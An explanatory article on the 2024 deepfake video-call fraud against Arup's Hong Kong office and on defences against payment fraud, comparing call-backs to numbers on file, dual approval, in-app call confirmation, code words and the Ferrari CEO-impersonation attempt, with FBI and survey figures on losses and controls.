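A payee-name check can show an employee that an account belongs to someone unexpected, but not whether their boss ordered the payment. To find that out, they have to ask the boss. In January 2024, an employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) after a video call on which he thought he had heard the order confirmed.

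### How the fraud worked

Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company. Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Police statements and news reports give this sequence:

1. In mid-January, the employee, who worked in finance at the Hong Kong office, received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain. It mentioned a secret transaction, which made him suspect phishing, according to a CNN report republished by KTVZ, an American television station.
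2. The sender invited him to a group video call. He joined despite his doubts and lost them when he saw the CFO and several colleagues, as Chen and Hu recount in *Deep sham* (2024).
3. The supposed CFO gave instructions for the payments, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message.
4. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, averaging HK$13.3 million each.
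5. He then checked with the British head office, according to Fortune (2024), and realised that he had been deceived. Police received a report on 29 January.

A police superintendent said of the call, "Everyone you see is fake" (Kong, *'Everyone looked real'*). The fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance using public footage of the people they were imitating, according to the Hong Kong government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a June 2024 reply to a legislator. Police said some of the footage came from YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam*, 2024). The employee only introduced himself briefly during the meeting.

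Arup said the fraudsters had not broken into any of its systems. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025). He later tried to make a live fake video of himself with free software. It took about 45 minutes, and he didn't find the result very convincing.

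### Why the video call reassured him

The employee was right to be suspicious of the request for secrecy, which a fraudster needs no matter how well the email is written. He then treated the video call as a second source of evidence, but the people who wrote the email had also arranged the call.

Suppose the Arup employee thought there was a 50% chance of fraud before the call. If only one fraudster in 100 could fake a meeting with his colleagues, a convincing meeting would cut that chance to about 1%. But a fraudster who invites someone to a video call has prepared to fake it. If 90 in 100 such fraudsters can do so convincingly, a convincing call cuts the chance of fraud only to about 47%.

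His assumption was understandable in January 2024. Police said earlier scams had mostly used one-to-one video calls, and this was the first they had seen in Hong Kong with a group of fake participants. A call to head office before the first transfer would very probably have exposed the fraud, as his check did a week later.

### The rule of a call-back

In a call-back, the recipient confirms a request through a separate channel that they choose, using contact details they had before the request arrived. A second channel is not enough without both of these safeguards, though some official advice recommends only a second channel. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024), an alert about fraud against businesses, recommends "secondary channels" for confirming changes to account information. The Arup employee could have believed he was following that advice, because a video call is a different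 channel from email.

Wells Fargo's *Tips to avoid business email compromise (BEC)* is more precise, telling the American bank's customers to call a known number, not one from the message. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) includes an account from a company that ignored this. Someone posing as a client emailed new bank details, and the accounts department called the number in the email to confirm them. The company escaped only by luck. It failed to update the details correctly, so its first payment went to the real client. When the fraudster demanded money again, the company sent a wire transfer, but the fraudulent account couldn't receive one.

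Looking up contact details is safer than using those in the message, but fraudsters can plant fake details elsewhere too. Help Net Security's *Fake FBI agents target people who already got scammed* (2026) describes AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI official appears to send people to a copy of the IC3 complaints site. The FBI (2025) asks people reporting fraud by fake bank staff to mention any "SEO poisoning", in which criminals push a fake site up the search results. A number on a bank card or in an old contract avoids this problem.

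Fraudsters can also get false details into a company's records. Another company told the Association that a scammer had taken over a supplier's mailbox, sent false invoices and asked for a change of bank details. Staff entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them. A fraudster could also ask a company to update a supplier's phone number in March and its bank account in April, so that the April call-back reaches the fraudster. Companies therefore need to confirm a new phone number by calling the old one.

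### Calling a number on file

If a company calls a supplier on its usual number and is told that the new bank details are right, it knows that the person answering that phone vouches for them. To get past this check, a fraudster has to control the line or have an accomplice there. One way to take control of a line is a SIM swap, in which a criminal gets a phone company to move someone's number to another SIM card. The FBI received 971 SIM swap complaints in 2025, compared with 24,768 about business email compromise.

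A text message is a weaker check than a call. The Association found that 36% of organisations that reported fraud through company phones had received fraudulent texts from a known number after a criminal compromised the phone. U.S. Bank suggests calling an executive's official number or confirming by company email, but email confirmation fails if the fraudster is already reading that mailbox.

The caller should ask the supplier to state the account number, or read out the one on the invoice for the supplier to check, and should also confirm the amount. Asking only "Did you send us an invoice?" is not enough, because the supplier may truthfully answer yes even if a fraudster intercepted the invoice and changed the account number. The Association reports that 39% of organisations still receive genuine emails that fraudsters have intercepted.

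### Two people approving a payment

Dual approval means that no single person can request, approve and carry out a payment. Approval by two people does not show that the request is genuine, and the second approval adds most when that person checks something the first did not. If each approver independently catches half of the fraudulent requests, a quarter get past both, but if the second trusts the first, half get through, as they would with one approver.

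The same deception might have reached a second approver at Arup. According to The Standard's *$200m lost following CFO's order in meeting*, the fake CFO also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video call. The company with the hacked supplier also put the false invoices through all its normal approval steps. Dual approval would protect better if one of the two approvers had to make the call-back.

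Many firms require a senior manager's approval only for payments above a certain amount. A fraudster who knows the limit can split a large payment into smaller ones, and one who impersonates a senior manager can claim that the payment is already approved.

### Checking a call that claims to come from a bank

A bank customer who gets an unexpected call can hang up and ring the number on their card. Some banks, including Singapore's major ones, make this check quicker by confirming their calls inside their apps. The app of Monzo, a British bank, shows customers whether its staff are on the phone to them. Because the confirmation comes through the customer's existing login, a fraudster can't produce it by faking a voice or a phone number.

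In-app confirmation helps only if customers know to expect it. A fraudulent caller can say that the app is down, or trigger a real payment request and present it as the confirmation. The French frauds in which a caller asks the customer to approve a payment "to cancel it" already rely on this kind of confusion. An app should therefore make confirming a call look very different from approving a payment.

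Britain also has a short number, 159, that connects callers to their bank if the bank takes part. Stop Scams UK, an industry group, launched it in 2021. Customers can remember three digits, so they don't need to search for a number that a fraudster may have planted. Since 159 only receives calls, anyone who seems to be calling from it is a fraudster.

Dialling 159 shows that the customer has reached the bank, whose staff can then look into the earlier call. It doesn't show that the person the customer is about to pay is honest. The check can also fail if the fraudster persuades the customer to stay on the line, or if an old landline keeps the first call open after the customer hangs up. Using a different phone solves the landline problem.

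Hong Kong's police run a helpline, 18222, for people who suspect a scam. An adviser may recognise a common trick but can't know whether a company's CFO ordered a payment, so calling the helpline doesn't replace confirming the order through another channel.

In 2025 the FBI counted about 4,700 complaints of account takeover, a category its report links to criminals posing as bank support staff. Losses came to $359.7 million, or about $76,500 per complaint.

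### Code words and the question at Ferrari

Unlike a call-back, which tests the channel, a code word tests what the other person knows, so it also works on a call from a stranger. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) advises families to agree on a secret word or phrase. This helps guard against scams such as a call in a grandchild's cloned voice asking for money after an accident. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to such "distress" scams in which the FBI suspects AI was used.

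The right code word shows that the caller knows the secret, but using it even once exposes it, unlike the secret key behind a digital signature. A fraudster who overhears the word or finds it in a family chat can use it later. Families may also forget the word, or give in when a frightened caller claims to have forgotten it. They can fall back on calling the relative's usual number.

A Ferrari executive found a substitute for a code word during a call. In July 2024, he received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They came from an unfamiliar number with a different profile picture, according to Bloomberg's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO* (2024). A caller who sounded like Vigna then said he was using another phone because the deal was confidential. He said it might run into trouble over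 China and required a currency transaction.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed slight oddities in its tone. When he apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

This check worked even though the fraudster had chosen the channel, because the answer came from a private conversation. A wrong answer from someone who ought to know is strong evidence of fraud, but a right answer is weaker evidence that the caller is genuine. A fraudster who had read the two men's messages might have known the book, and the real Vigna might have forgotten it. Calling Vigna's usual number would have avoided both problems.

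The Arup employee had fewer chances to ask questions because the recording left no room for conversation. Asking for an answer would have exposed it, but the supposed CFO dominated the meeting and left quickly. A police inspector told The Standard that fraudsters pose as bosses because subordinates don't usually interrupt them.

The Ferrari story rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Cases like this reach the press because the question worked, so the story can't show how often such questions work. It does show how little effort the check took compared with the loss a fraudulent transfer would have caused.

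### What firms lose and how often they call back

Business email compromise is the main category in which a call-back could prevent a loss. FBI figures show more complaints and higher losses in 2025, but a lower average loss:

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

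Only 135 complaints in 2025 mentioned AI, with losses of $30 million. Like the phishing figure, this is probably an undercount. Faked meetings still seem to be a small part of the problem. The Hong Kong government says police there received only three deepfake fraud cases from January to November 2024.

The advice to confirm payment requests in person or by phone is older than these fakes. It appears on the FBI's page *Business Email Compromise*, which dates from about 2020.

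Most large firms say they do so. The Association for Financial Professionals surveyed 465 people who manage company money in January 2026. These are some of the measures they reported, with the share of users who rated each one "very effective":

| Measure | Firms using it | "Very effective" |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a contact on a number from official records | 94% | 63% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | 94% | 52% |
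| Passcodes known only to the two parties to a transfer | 42% | 52% |
| Training staff to spot fraudulent emails | 96% | 42% |

Calling a number on file got the highest rating of any measure in the survey. But the ratings are the opinions of people who run the controls, and the survey doesn't compare losses at firms that call back with losses at similar firms that don't. About 59% of respondents work for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, so the 94% figure is weak evidence about small firms. It also measures policy more than practice, since a hurried employee at a company with the rule can still ring the number in the email.

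A convincing trial could require call-backs in some departments but not others, and send all of them realistic requests to change bank details. The researchers would count how many false changes got through and measure how long genuine ones took. A trial that measured only fraud losses would have to be very large, because few departments suffer a large fraud in any year.

### What checking costs

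The phone calls cost little compared with the losses. Suppose a firm handles 20 changes of bank details a month and each call takes 10 minutes. The calls would take 40 hours a year and cost $2,000 at $50 an hour. Preventing one loss of $123,000, the FBI's average for 2025, would cover the cost of about 61 years of calls. A firm with two changes a month would spend four hours a year on them.

Dual approval is harder for a small firm, which may have only one person who handles payments. The owner can be the second approver, but payments then wait whenever the owner is away. Smaller firms also tend to recover less of the money they lose. Among organisations in the Association's survey that had suffered payments fraud, 48% of those with revenue below $1 billion recovered less than a tenth of the money, compared with 31% of larger ones.

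For others, the main drawback of calling back is delay. A supplier may not answer, or a real deal may have a deadline. The Association recommends setting standard payment times and examining emergency payments closely, which makes it harder for a fraudster to exploit urgency. If the request is genuine, a call-back only postpones it, while deleting the email would leave it unanswered.

Delay after a fraud is more expensive. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze $1.16 billion in 3,900 cases and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%. In one case, home buyers sent $449,000 to an account named in an email that imitated their lawyers, and the bank froze the money while all of it was still there. The team's cases probably went better than most, because victims had to report them soon enough for the team to act. Checking after paying is therefore still worthwhile, and the Arup employee might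 have limited the loss by calling head office after the first of his 15 transfers.

Calling a boss to ask whether a request is really theirs can also feel like an accusation, particularly after a video meeting. A company can remove much of the awkwardness by requiring the call for every unusual payment, even when an executive asks for it. The rule also has to cover confidential deals, because a demand for secrecy otherwise stops employees from asking the people who could expose the fraud.

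### What live voice and video fakes change

The Arup meeting was a recording. Hong Kong police responded by advising people to ask others on video calls to turn their heads, and an inspector suggested having them cover part of their faces. These tests rely on faults in the software, as the old advice on phishing relied on faults in the writing. The FBI still lists distorted hands and lagging voices as signs of a fake, but also warns that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one.

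In the Association's survey, 7% of organisations that had faced payments fraud reported a deepfake attempt. Fakes that can hold a conversation would affect the checks differently:

| Check | Effect of a convincing live fake |
|---|---|
| Calling a number on file | Little, unless the fraudster has taken over the line. In that case, recognising the voice no longer helps. |
| Two approvers | The fraudster can call each of them separately in the boss's voice. |
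| In-app confirmation | The fake can't create the notification, but a persuasive caller may talk the customer out of looking for it. |
| 159 | None once the customer has dialled, but the caller can try to keep them on the line. |
| Code word | The fake doesn't know the word, but a familiar voice in distress makes it harder to insist on one. |
| Personal question | Software can find public facts during the call, so only private ones are useful. |

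In May 2024, a fraudster posing as a CFO kept an employee of another company in Hong Kong on a video call for nearly 30 minutes and obtained almost HK$4 million. Police believe the fraudster played altered public footage in that case too. With a live fake, a fraudster could answer questions and turn the fake's head on request, so the call-back would still be needed even after a long conversation.
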